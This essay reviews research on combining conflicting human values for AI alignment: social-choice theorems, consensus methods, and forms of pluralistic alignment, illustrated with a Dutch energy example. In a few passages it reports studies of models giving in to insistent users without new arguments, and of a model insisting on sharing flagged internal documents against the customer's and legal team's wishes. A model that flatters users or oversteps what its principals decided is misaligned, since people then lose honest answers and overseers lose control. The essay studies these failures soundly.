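No rule has all four. Majority voting, for example, can fail the first. Suppose a third of the residents rank the policies wind, roofs, waiting. Another third rank them roofs, waiting, wind, and the rest rank them waiting, wind, roofs. Two thirds then prefer wind to roofs, two thirds prefer roofs to waiting, and two thirds prefer waiting to wind, so no policy beats both of the others. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two.

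Arrow's theorem assumes that people provide only rankings, but the weights and judgements in a value system can also show how much better one option is than another. Abia and colleagues point to work by Amartya Sen that extends Arrow's framework to such graded preferences. If scores are comparable between people, adding them up satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. The total for wind doesn't depend on the score for waiting, an option that everyone scores higher than another gets a higher total, and totals always form a consistent ranking.

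Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people's grades measure how strongly they prefer each option but can't be compared between people. Grades can avoid the result only if a step of 0.1 means the same for Femke as it does for Douwe, and putting both of them on a scale from −1 to 1 doesn't ensure that.

The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues only partly benefits from this escape. When it averages graded judgements and weights at *p* = 2, no third option can affect the order of two others, and the scores always form a ranking. But the battery park example shows that the method can violate the Pareto condition, which adding up people's scores would have satisfied. In the Dutch data, the priorities are only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies in full. Averaging the positions orders the values as the Borda count would, which violates independence.

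### Claims that fair alignment is impossible

Several papers from 2026 draw broader conclusions from results like Arrow's. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) had two language model agents debate for three rounds how to allocate scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent had documents setting out an ethical framework. The other had no such documents, or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. Their final joint allocation could meet fairness standards that neither agent would have met alone.

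Chaki and colleagues conclude that deliberation "navigates rather than resolves" Arrow's constraint, and that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. The second claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. The theorem concerns rules that turn every possible set of rankings into a group ranking, whereas the hospital agents exchanged numerical proposals and reasons. The theorem also doesn't define a fair allocation.

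Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that universal moral alignment has a structural limit in the objective itself. They recommend replacing it with pluralistic approaches that make the decision procedure explicit and keep disagreement visible. The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem. Arrow's theorem applies to elections too, and people still hold them, because a rule that violates one condition in some cases can be good enough for the preferences people actually have.

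*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* makes the strongest claim, that fair alignment with several stakeholders in a single system is "impossible as such". It cites a manuscript by Henselmans and others, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, but doesn't reproduce the argument, so the paper itself only asserts the claim. It does say that the difficulty goes away if every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it, because no paradox of the kind Sen described in 1970 can then arise.

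Sen's paradox sets personal freedom against unanimity. Suppose that a manufacturer offers the village one small garden turbine, which can go in Douwe's garden, in Femke's garden or nowhere. Douwe would rather have no turbine, but if there must be one, he wants it in his own garden, where he can hide it behind trees. Femke would most like Douwe to take it, and she would take it herself rather than see it refused. If people decide about their own gardens, then:

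- Femke's garden beats no turbine, because she would accept one.
- No turbine beats Douwe's garden, because he wouldn't.
- Douwe's garden beats Femke's, because both of them prefer it.

Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over even one personal matter each. For some sets of preferences, meeting both conditions would mean that every option loses to another. This is a problem for a system that serves several people with rights against each other. A fair compromise may still be possible, since we might decide that one person's wishes about another person's garden shouldn't count.

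Current systems don't always manage the easy case either. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine language models in three simulated jobs, including trials in which all the stakeholders and authorities agreed. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, GPT-5.4 always took the agreed option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in roughly seven trials out of ten, where guessing would have achieved five. It sometimes insisted on giving a customer details from internal documents after the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked to read the published policy instead. (Both companies have released newer models since.)

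### Who gains by lying

People may misreport their values to influence a consensus. Using the median made this useless in the example with five priorities, and it always does so on a single scale if everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own position. A resident who gives a false number can only leave the median where it is or move it further from what they want.

A mean gives everyone some reason to exaggerate. With priorities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the resident at 0.3 can claim 0 and pull the mean from 0.40 down to 0.34. The midpoint between the extremes, which is the consensus at *p* = ∞, is even more vulnerable to exaggeration. If a resident below 0.5 claims 0 and another above 0.5 claims 1, the consensus is 0.5 regardless of anyone's actual priorities.

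The median no longer protects against misreporting when several numbers jointly determine a decision. Suppose Femke wants a wind farm because it is cheap, but honestly rates it at −0.6 on landscape. Her two neighbours rate it at −0.2 and 0.4, so the median is −0.2. If Femke claims 0.4 instead, the median rises to 0.4, and the wind farm's overall score rises by 0.3 if landscape has a weight of 0.5. This moves the consensus on landscape further from her real judgement, but she still benefits because she wants the wind farm and doesn't care about the landscape rating for its own sake.

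Some residents would do better by not answering. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists participation among the requirements that a system for collective control of AI should meet, meaning that people must never get a worse outcome by giving their preferences. Separate averaging violates this requirement in the battery example. If only Femke takes part, the consensus is her value system and the park goes ahead. Douwe also wants the park, but if he takes part too, the consensus rejects it.

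### Who chooses the rule

A consensus also depends on who takes part, how much weight each person gets and which *p* is used. All three choices are value judgements, so somebody has to settle some disagreements about values before using the method to settle others.

The choice of weights can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 residents favour a wind farm and 40 oppose it, including all 10 who live next to the site. With equal weights, the wind farm wins 60 to 40. If each of the 10 neighbours counts as four people, it loses 60 to 70. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that anonymity, the usual requirement that a rule treat everyone identically, would forbid such weights even though people who are more affected may deserve more consideration. Anonymity also doesn't ensure that anyone is considered at all, because a system that ignored every stakeholder would satisfy it.

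Abia and colleagues let the decision-maker choose *p* and describe when different values might suit. A city might choose *p* = ∞ to help fund wheelchair ramps, which matter greatly to a few people and not at all to most. It might choose *p* = 1 if a small group wants only to undermine the participatory budget. The formula does not distinguish between these two groups, so the city first decides whose views deserve more influence and then picks *p* accordingly.

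They also suggest that an intermediate *p* could compensate for low turnout among poorer residents. This seems unsuitable, because *p* gives more influence to people with unusual values, whatever their income. If poorer residents have fairly typical values, raising *p* will hardly help them, and it may help a few rich people with unusual values. Giving more weight to each poorer participant would compensate for low turnout directly.

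One response is to ask people which principle they want. Like Lera-Leri and colleagues, Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, treat *p* = 1 as utilitarian and *p* = ∞ as egalitarian. They collect each party's preference between the two, combine these preferences at *p* = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result barely changes, and average the results. They then pick the *p* whose result is closest to that average and use it to combine the value systems themselves.

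They tested the method on European Social Survey data, with countries as the parties. The values were tradition and having a good time, and the decision was whether to support a social benefit scheme across the European Union. To measure principles, they used a question on whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards, and counted agreement as egalitarian. The method chose *p* = 2.5. Each country then "voted" for whichever of five consensuses was closest to its own value system:

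| Method | First-choice votes |
|---|---|
| *p* chosen from the countries' principles (2.5) | 10 |
| *p* where the consensus is equally far from both extremes (2.2) | 7 |
| *p* = 1 | 4 |
| *p* = 10, as a stand-in for ∞ | 1 |
| Several values of *p* at once | 1 |

This win means little in practice, because the five consensuses are almost identical. The priority for tradition ranges from 0.35 to 0.37, and support for the scheme ranges from −0.02 to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of eight further tests with artificial principle preferences, the equidistant *p*, which requires no information about anyone's principles, got the most first-choice votes. The exception was the test in which people's principles strongly favoured their own values.

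Closeness may be the wrong test, though. Someone can accept a consensus far from their own values because the rule that produced it was fair, which is the best reason for asking people about principles. But the survey question is a poor way to ask, because a person can want small differences in income without wanting the two most extreme countries to determine a group's values.

Asking people also just moves the value judgement to an earlier step. Somebody still has to decide which principles to offer, how to combine the answers and when to stop raising *p*. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that their procedure isn't completely unbiased, and that a looser stopping rule would favour lower values of *p*. They also point out that members of a minority could pretend to be egalitarian to gain influence. They set this aside by assuming that everyone answers without regard to their own position.

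The regress can stop where people accept a procedure. *Relative Principals* describes "fair process" views of alignment, under which a system can count as aligned if its stakeholders regard the way it got its objectives as legitimate, even if they still disagree about values. The paper objects that agreement on a procedure does not remove other sources of misalignment, such as a system that pursues the agreed objective badly. Residents can also vote on *p* and even on the weights, but someone has to decide who the residents are before the first vote. In Súdwest-Fryslân that could be the elected council, whose choice would be legitimate in the ordinary democratic sense but not neutral.

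### Several agreements instead of one

Asking people about principles still produces a single consensus for everyone. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present a four-step method that lets people whose values differ too much form separate groups.

1. Each party supplies a table of judgements, a set of weights and two tolerance bounds. The bounds are meant to specify how far a shared table and shared weights may be from the party's own.
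2. Two parties become neighbours if their tables are close enough for both of them and their weights are too. The less tolerant of the two sets the limit.
3. Each party moves its numbers a little towards its neighbours' and a little back towards its own original position. The method then redraws the links, so some neighbours separate and others meet.
4. This repeats until the numbers settle. Parties connected by a chain of links form a group and end up with the same value system.

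For the judgements, the third step is

$$X_i(t+1)=X_i(t)+\varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}\big(X_j(t)-X_i(t)\big)+\alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i\big(X_i(t)\big)$$

Here $X_i(t)$ is party *i*'s current table, $N_i(t)$ is its current set of neighbours, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that controls how fast neighbours' tables move towards each other. The last term pulls the party's table back towards its original, and this pull fades over time so that a group can reach agreement. If any number leaves the permitted scale, the method moves it to the nearest permitted value.

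The pull is stronger for values the party cares about. If $\omega_i(v)$ is the weight of value *v*, each gap is divided by $1-\omega_i(v)$ and then squared, and the party's satisfaction falls as these squares grow. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* gives an example in which four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four were in one group, their shared rating would be about 3.1, below the plain average of 3.5, because the second friend cares most about safety and so has the most influence.

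This partly fixes the problem in the battery example. In the version with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Femke has about 80 times as much influence as Douwe over the judgement on cost, and Douwe has the same advantage over her on landscape. If they were tolerant enough to share a group, the park would score 0.38 under their consensus, compared with −0.3 under separate averages. The fix isn't guaranteed to work in other cases, because influence isn't exactly proportional to weight.

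The method checks only the current gap between neighbours, so a party can end up further from its starting position than its tolerance allows. Suppose that five residents give landscape the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each will tolerate a gap of 0.25. Each resident is within 0.25 of the next, so all five form a chain and can settle together at 0.5. The residents at the two ends are then 0.4 from their original weights, well beyond the 0.25 they said they would accept.

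Nobody in the two case studies stated a tolerance. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the bounds from the distances between pairs of parties and applied the same bounds to every party. The first quartile is the distance that a quarter of the pairs fall within, and the maximum is the distance between the two parties furthest apart.

| Tolerance | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among European countries |
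|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not tested |

Tighter bounds give people a consensus closer to their own value system, but this is partly automatic. With 876 groups, every Dutch participant would have a perfect match and the municipality would have no summary. At the tightest bound, the method produced one large group and many groups of one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer eight groups to 45 because satisfaction is nearly as high and the result is easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but choosing a tolerance now requires the same kind of judgement as choosing *p* did.

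The European split is the better argument for several agreements. One group, mainly Eastern European countries together with Italy and Portugal, leans towards religiosity, while the other, mainly Western European countries, leans towards permissiveness.

The paper's text attributes the more favourable judgements of divorce and same-sex parenting to the religiosity group, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the country data, Georgia has both the highest priority for religiosity and the lowest judgement of divorce under that value. With the labels corrected, the agreements are:

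| | Religious respondents | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce, religiosity group | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Divorce, permissiveness group | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Same-sex parenting, religiosity group | −0.62 | −0.38 |
| Same-sex parenting, permissiveness group | 0.11 | 0.32 |

On same-sex parenting, non-religious respondents in the first group are more negative than religious respondents in the second. A single consensus hides this difference, and two agreements describe these countries much better. Depending on *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues put the judgement of non-religious Europeans between −0.08 and 0.19. That range is far from the −0.38 of one group, and whether the result is above or below zero depends mainly on the formula.

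### One policy for eight groups

Describing people's values more accurately doesn't settle which policy to choose when they have to share one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that Súdwest-Fryslân could adopt different energy policies in different areas if each area has a large majority from one group. But people with similar values don't necessarily live near each other, and a turbine in one village is visible from the next.

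If the municipality needs a single policy, it has to aggregate again, this time across groups. Weighting each group's average by its size gives the average of all residents, so the grouping changes nothing. Counting every group equally gives small groups disproportionate influence. With 45 groups, 23 people could outvote the other 853 if each of the 23 formed a group alone. Residents would also have a reason to claim that they tolerated no compromise, because a group of one would count as much as the largest group.

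The municipality could instead look for a policy that every group can live with. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues ranked the six policies for each of the eight groups by how close each policy's scores were to the best possible and how far they were from the worst. Every policy ranks first or joint first for at least one group and last or joint last for at least one other. Storage comes closest to a compromise, since only one group ranks it last, tied with two others. But counting groups doesn't account for how many people are in that group or how strongly they object.

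Some of the policies can be combined. Participants divided their points among several, and a plan could include both energy storage and a few large generation sites. But the municipality can't both take charge of energy and leave it to the market, and the groups disagree about which it should do. Two groups rank leaving energy to the market first and municipal leadership last or joint last, while a third ranks municipal leadership joint first and the market last.

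## Serving many value systems without merging them

A language model, unlike a municipality, can give Femke and Douwe different answers or describe several views in one answer, so nobody has to average their value systems first.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The "Overton window" is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) On energy, the model would set out the case for the wind farm and the case for rooftop panels.
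- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers from a perspective that somebody has specified. Douwe asks for advice that puts landscape first, and gets it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of residents prefer wind, it recommends wind in 60% of conversations.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. Only 29 specified both the form of pluralism they aimed for and whose views defined success. Some of the 29 covered more than one such combination, for a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. The review suggests that researchers have studied the forms very unevenly, though it doesn't cover the whole field.

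### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the minimum is too high, the model leaves out small groups, such as the people who live next to the turbines. If it is too low, the model gives false balance to views with little support.

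Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models represent the range of views on contested questions. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote down their view on three of 60 questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A group's view counted as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of views covered.

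On gun control, for example, participants held six distinct views. An answer that covered only the most popular one (61%) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it would raise the score to 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39 on the plain score and 0.48 on the weighted one. All eight models' answers combined would have covered only 0.69 of the views. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52 on the weighted measure, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so they weren't simply siding with the majority.

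A perfect score may be impossible for any single answer. If an answer gives six groups a sixth of its space each, all six may feel only partly represented. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

Political neutrality seems to differ from pluralism. Models that people had judged more neutral in an earlier study tended to score lower on pluralism, which would make sense if a bland centrist answer represents hardly anyone. But a correlation of −0.41 across only seven models could easily be chance.

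Training can make a model's answers cover more perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for matching as many perspectives as possible on a reference list and for keeping its own perspectives distinct, so that it can't score well by rephrasing a single view. On an automatic test of coverage, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7. The original model averaged 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives and 16.6 when it didn't.

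That is a large gain, and Fu and colleagues report that the model also did well on the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. However, a machine generated the perspectives on the reference list, and people then reviewed them. The main test therefore shows that the model reproduces the list, which is weaker evidence that people would feel represented.

A model can also raise the right topics without conveying what people think about them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. Gemini 2.5, prompted with a variety of personas, covered 98% of the topics people raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of the perspectives people took. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models made the opposite error when reading a discussion, overestimating how many distinct viewpoints it contained.

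Users can unintentionally narrow the range of views a model gives them. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's answers to open questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell once the user had revealed a belief. If Douwe mentions that he hates turbines, he becomes less likely to read the case for them.

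Better coverage would help Femke and Douwe understand each other and might change their minds about the facts, but it wouldn't settle what the municipality should build.

### Adopting a requested perspective

A steered model is given a description of a perspective, such as a country, a profession or a value, and answers from that perspective. Steering matters because models have defaults that many users don't share. According to *POW* (2025), most models lean left and liberal unless a prompt gives them a role, and GPT-5-mini is among those that lean furthest. The models also differed in how much of the political spectrum they would express. One covered 6% of it, while another covered 53% but kept mostly to authoritarian views.

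A prompt can change an answer without making it more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the model with evidence about the group *g* that it is supposed to represent, both before and after steering:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is how the group's members answer, $P_0$ is how the model answers by default, $P_{s=g}$ is how it answers when steered, and *D* measures distance. Steering has helped if the result is positive.

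Suppose that 70% of local farmers prefer rooftop panels, and that the model recommends panels 50% of the time by default. When told to answer as a farmer, it recommends them 95% of the time. The model has moved in the right direction but overshot into a stereotype of farmers. Its error has grown from 20 percentage points to 25, so Δ is −0.05.

Correct answers don't necessarily show that a model is following the right priorities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though some followed the organisation's priorities far more closely than others. Femke and Douwe likewise both picked the wind farm for different reasons, and they stopped agreeing as soon as turbine prices rose.

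People who share an assistant can disagree about how to steer it. If one assistant advises a whole municipality, whoever specifies its perspective largely determines its advice. Sorensen and colleagues add that developers must also decide which perspectives to allow, which is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable.

### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism aims for a model that gives each answer as often as people in some population do. To build one, a developer needs data on those frequencies, usually from a survey. Such a model is useful for trying out survey questions or simulating a group of people. It is an odd way to give advice, since residents who asked which plan to support would be told wind or panels at random, with the odds set by each plan's popularity. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs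 tight control, and that a faithful match would include harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" presents early evidence that standard alignment training makes the distribution of a model's answers match the distribution of views in a population less closely. This is consistent with the arithmetic of RLHF, in which a typical penalty for drifting from the original model turns a 60–40 split among residents into a 98–2 split in the assistant's answers.

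A good match overall can hide serious errors. Suppose that two villages have the same number of residents, and that wind appeals to 80% of one village and 20% of the other. A model that gets the villages the wrong way round matches the municipality's 50% exactly while being 60 points off for each village. Averages can also hide missing views. If residents split 70–20–10 between three plans and the model answers 70–30–0, only a tenth of its answers are misplaced, but one resident in ten has disappeared. (Both examples adapt ones from Wu and Bodhwani.)

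Asking models is still a poor substitute for asking people. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used 48 combinations of models and prompts to estimate how people would rate text for politeness and offensiveness. For the median combination, the confidence interval contained the right figure 45% of the time for politeness and 9% of the time for offensiveness. More predictions wouldn't have helped, because the estimates were already precise but inaccurate.

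The same model can do well on one form of pluralism and badly on another. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to contested questions and argued for either side on request, but when they acted as judges, they took definite positions, even on whether it is better to watch sport on television. This complicates research on pluralism, which often relies on models as judges.

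### Personalisation and separate universes

Personalisation applies steering to one person at a time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts it as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because a system that accurately predicts what Femke wants may still represent the residents badly as a group.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes an extreme version of this idea. He divides value alignment into learning each person's values, combining them in a way everyone accepts, and building a system that implements the result. He considers the combining step the hardest, and likely impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping it. A superintelligent AI would instead give each person a simulated universe that is indistinguishable from reality and adapts to their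 values, so Femke's could have cheap turbines and Douwe's an empty horizon.

Nobody would have to compromise. People could undo experiences they regretted, and if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would be limited to that universe. Yampolskiy concludes that the arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others' values served less well.

This claim is too strong, even if we grant the technology and Yampolskiy's assumption that somebody has already worked out how to learn people's values. Douwe may want real birds to survive, or want the company of his real friends, and a perfect imitation gives him neither. Yampolskiy would allow people to share a universe if they settle on a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce", but they would still have to combine their values, only in a smaller group.

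Yampolskiy acknowledges that an AI would still have to manage the physical world, allocate resources to the simulated universes and stop people from sabotaging them. The computers running the simulations would also need electricity, so the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân would still have to choose between turbines and panels.

Today's personalised assistants are a modest version of the same idea, and they work well for private choices. When the choice is shared, an assistant can draft a good letter for Femke in favour of the wind farm and another for Douwe against it, but the municipality still has to decide whether to approve it.

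Public space is another case where people can't each have their own version. *LIVS* (2025) describes an image model that researchers trained on a community's judgements about designs for inclusive public spaces. About half of the comparisons came out neutral, which the paper attributes to persistent local tensions. (Some of the images may also just have been equally good.)

### Deliberation and public input

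Deliberation is meant to bring people's views closer before anyone makes a decision. The best-known experiment with AI is the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. In small groups, people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that each group might endorse, the participants criticised the chosen draft, and the model revised it. Across experiments involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and group members often moved towards a shared position.

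In *Relative Principals*, LaCroix counts the machine among the methods that try to represent conflicting perspectives instead of collapsing them into one signal. This is only partly right, because the machine also aggregates during the deliberation. It chooses between drafts by predicting how each participant would rank them and applying a voting rule to the predictions. It also produces a statement, not a decision, so Femke and Douwe could both endorse "clean energy that respects the landscape" and still disagree about every turbine.

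Public input can also shape the rules that a model follows. In Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al., 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on principles from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

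Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that those tests didn't measure whether the model represents a wider range of views. It may not, because choosing rules with wide support leaves out the ones people disagree about. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves disagreement.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from around the world on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants judged possible answers to value-laden questions, and OpenAI compared their judgements with what the document required. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI treated the participants' judgements as advice and changed the document in some cases but not in others.

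### Written rules for several parties

AI companies' specifications deal with conflict mainly by giving people different amounts of authority. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules override the instructions of a developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions override the user's. Developers and users can each adjust the model's behaviour within the limits set by those above them.

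Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has a similar structure. An operator, such as a company with a customer service assistant, may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Users who share a conversation can have authority over different matters, as in a firm where one person is responsible for design and another for the budget. The model should treat outsiders, such as the other side in a negotiation, honestly and considerately, but it doesn't represent them.

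These rules settle many conflicts by setting whose instruction takes priority. They are less help when Femke and Douwe are both users with equal authority, and they give little say to a neighbour who lives beside the turbines and never uses the assistant. The company also makes a value judgement when it decides the order of authority.

Models may not apply such rules consistently. In one simulated job in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, an AI agent that monitors an industrial site detects a leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but the company's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the most severe versions, the leak threatens a wildlife reserve and a school.

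Each scenario had five versions that differed in wording but not in anything morally relevant. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and none of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs. The scenarios were scripted and each came down to a single decision, so they don't show how often models behave this way in practice. Still, a decision about a chemical leak would be hard to defend if it depended on how the report was worded.

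Another approach is to give every stakeholder a separate agent. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for travel recommendations, where tourists want a good trip, hotels want guests, and local communities want to avoid overcrowding. Each agent ranks the destinations without access to the other agents' preferences. A voting rule, such as the Borda count, then combines the rankings.

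The agents could instead negotiate in ordinary language, but Forster and colleagues cite evidence that this favours agents that speak first or argue more fluently. They also cite a comparison in which a language model acting as mediator could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to increase overall utility. So the choice between negotiating and voting is not neutral either. They have not yet tested their own design.

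### Hidden conflict and shared decisions

LaCroix argues that an AI system can be aligned only with particular people, and only to some degree. He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. His example of an easier case is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because it has a precise goal and few people have a direct stake in its output.

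LaCroix presents this as a hypothesis about how the sources of misalignment interact. It is convincing for conflicts between people, since a system with more users will encounter more such conflicts. It is less clear whether general systems are also harder to understand and direct, because Bao and colleagues note that language models have become better at following instructions.

Another criticism is that a model can look pluralistic by agreeing with each user in turn. If it tells Femke that wind is best and Douwe that solar panels are best, its answers may match the population perfectly, but neither learns that the other has a case. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible within each conversation, and that a model should change its position in response to reasons, not because a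 user insists.

In 198 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user made a claim, the model replied, and the user then insisted without giving any new argument. The model moved towards the user's position 73% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100 conversations. Both models kept their positions best on questions with a factual answer and worst on interpersonal and professional ones, where values matter most. In a third of the prompts the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't always a mistake.

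The study's other figures are less reliable. Independent coders judged only 18% of Claude's changes of position to be principled, but the user never offered a reason to change, so a low figure was likely. The coders classed 49% of the changes as giving in to pressure. They included ambiguous cases in that category, which would tend to inflate the figure, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a lower bound.

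A bigger problem is that the paper reports an average overall score of 0.21 for Claude, which is higher than its scoring method allows. The score multiplies three marks, one of which is 1 if the model's second reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses and 0 if it doesn't. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did this, so the average can't be higher than 0.116.

Regardless of the score, a system that mirrors each user hides the conflicts that a community would need to discuss. The remedy is an assistant that resists its users' values, but it would need some standard for when to resist. Vishwarupe and colleagues recognise this and ask whose idea of a good reason the standard would reflect.

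Bao and colleagues want models to recognise when a question needs a different process. When stakeholders have a lasting disagreement, a system could keep their positions separate, adapt to a context where one position has a legitimate claim, or pass the decision to a process in which the people affected take part. The researchers wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully met their criteria, and another 13.5% partly met them. The prompts were synthetic and the criteria reward the behaviour the paper recommends, so the result shows that models don't yet behave this way but doesn't establish that users are worse off for it.

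Defenders of aggregation can reply that none of this produces an energy plan. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about systems that keep a separate component for each perspective. Such a system still needs a rule for combining what the components produce:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k(x)\,P_k(y\mid x)$$

$P_k$ is how component *k* would answer question *x*, and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Weights based on population suit a system meant to reflect how common each view is, but a system meant to protect minorities needs different weights. Equal weights can be less fair than they look, because each side's influence then depends on how the developer divides up the views. If a system has one component for people who support turbines and one for people who oppose them, each side has half the influence. If the developer then splits the opponents' component into one for those who dislike the look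 and one for those who worry about birds, the opponents' influence rises to two thirds, even though nobody has changed their mind. Changing the weights can't help a group that has no component.

The reply is correct, and it also applies to deliberation. If residents talk until they all agree, their decision rule is unanimity, and any one of them can block a change. If they never decide, the existing energy system stays, which suits some residents better than others.

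But computing a decision doesn't give the people who lose a reason to accept it. LaCroix argues that institutions should determine how a system gets its objectives and how the people affected can challenge them. Suppose the wind farm wins. Douwe may accept the result if he had a vote, knew the rule in advance and can appeal. He has much less reason to accept the same decision from an assistant whose developer picked the weights, even if the calculation was identical.
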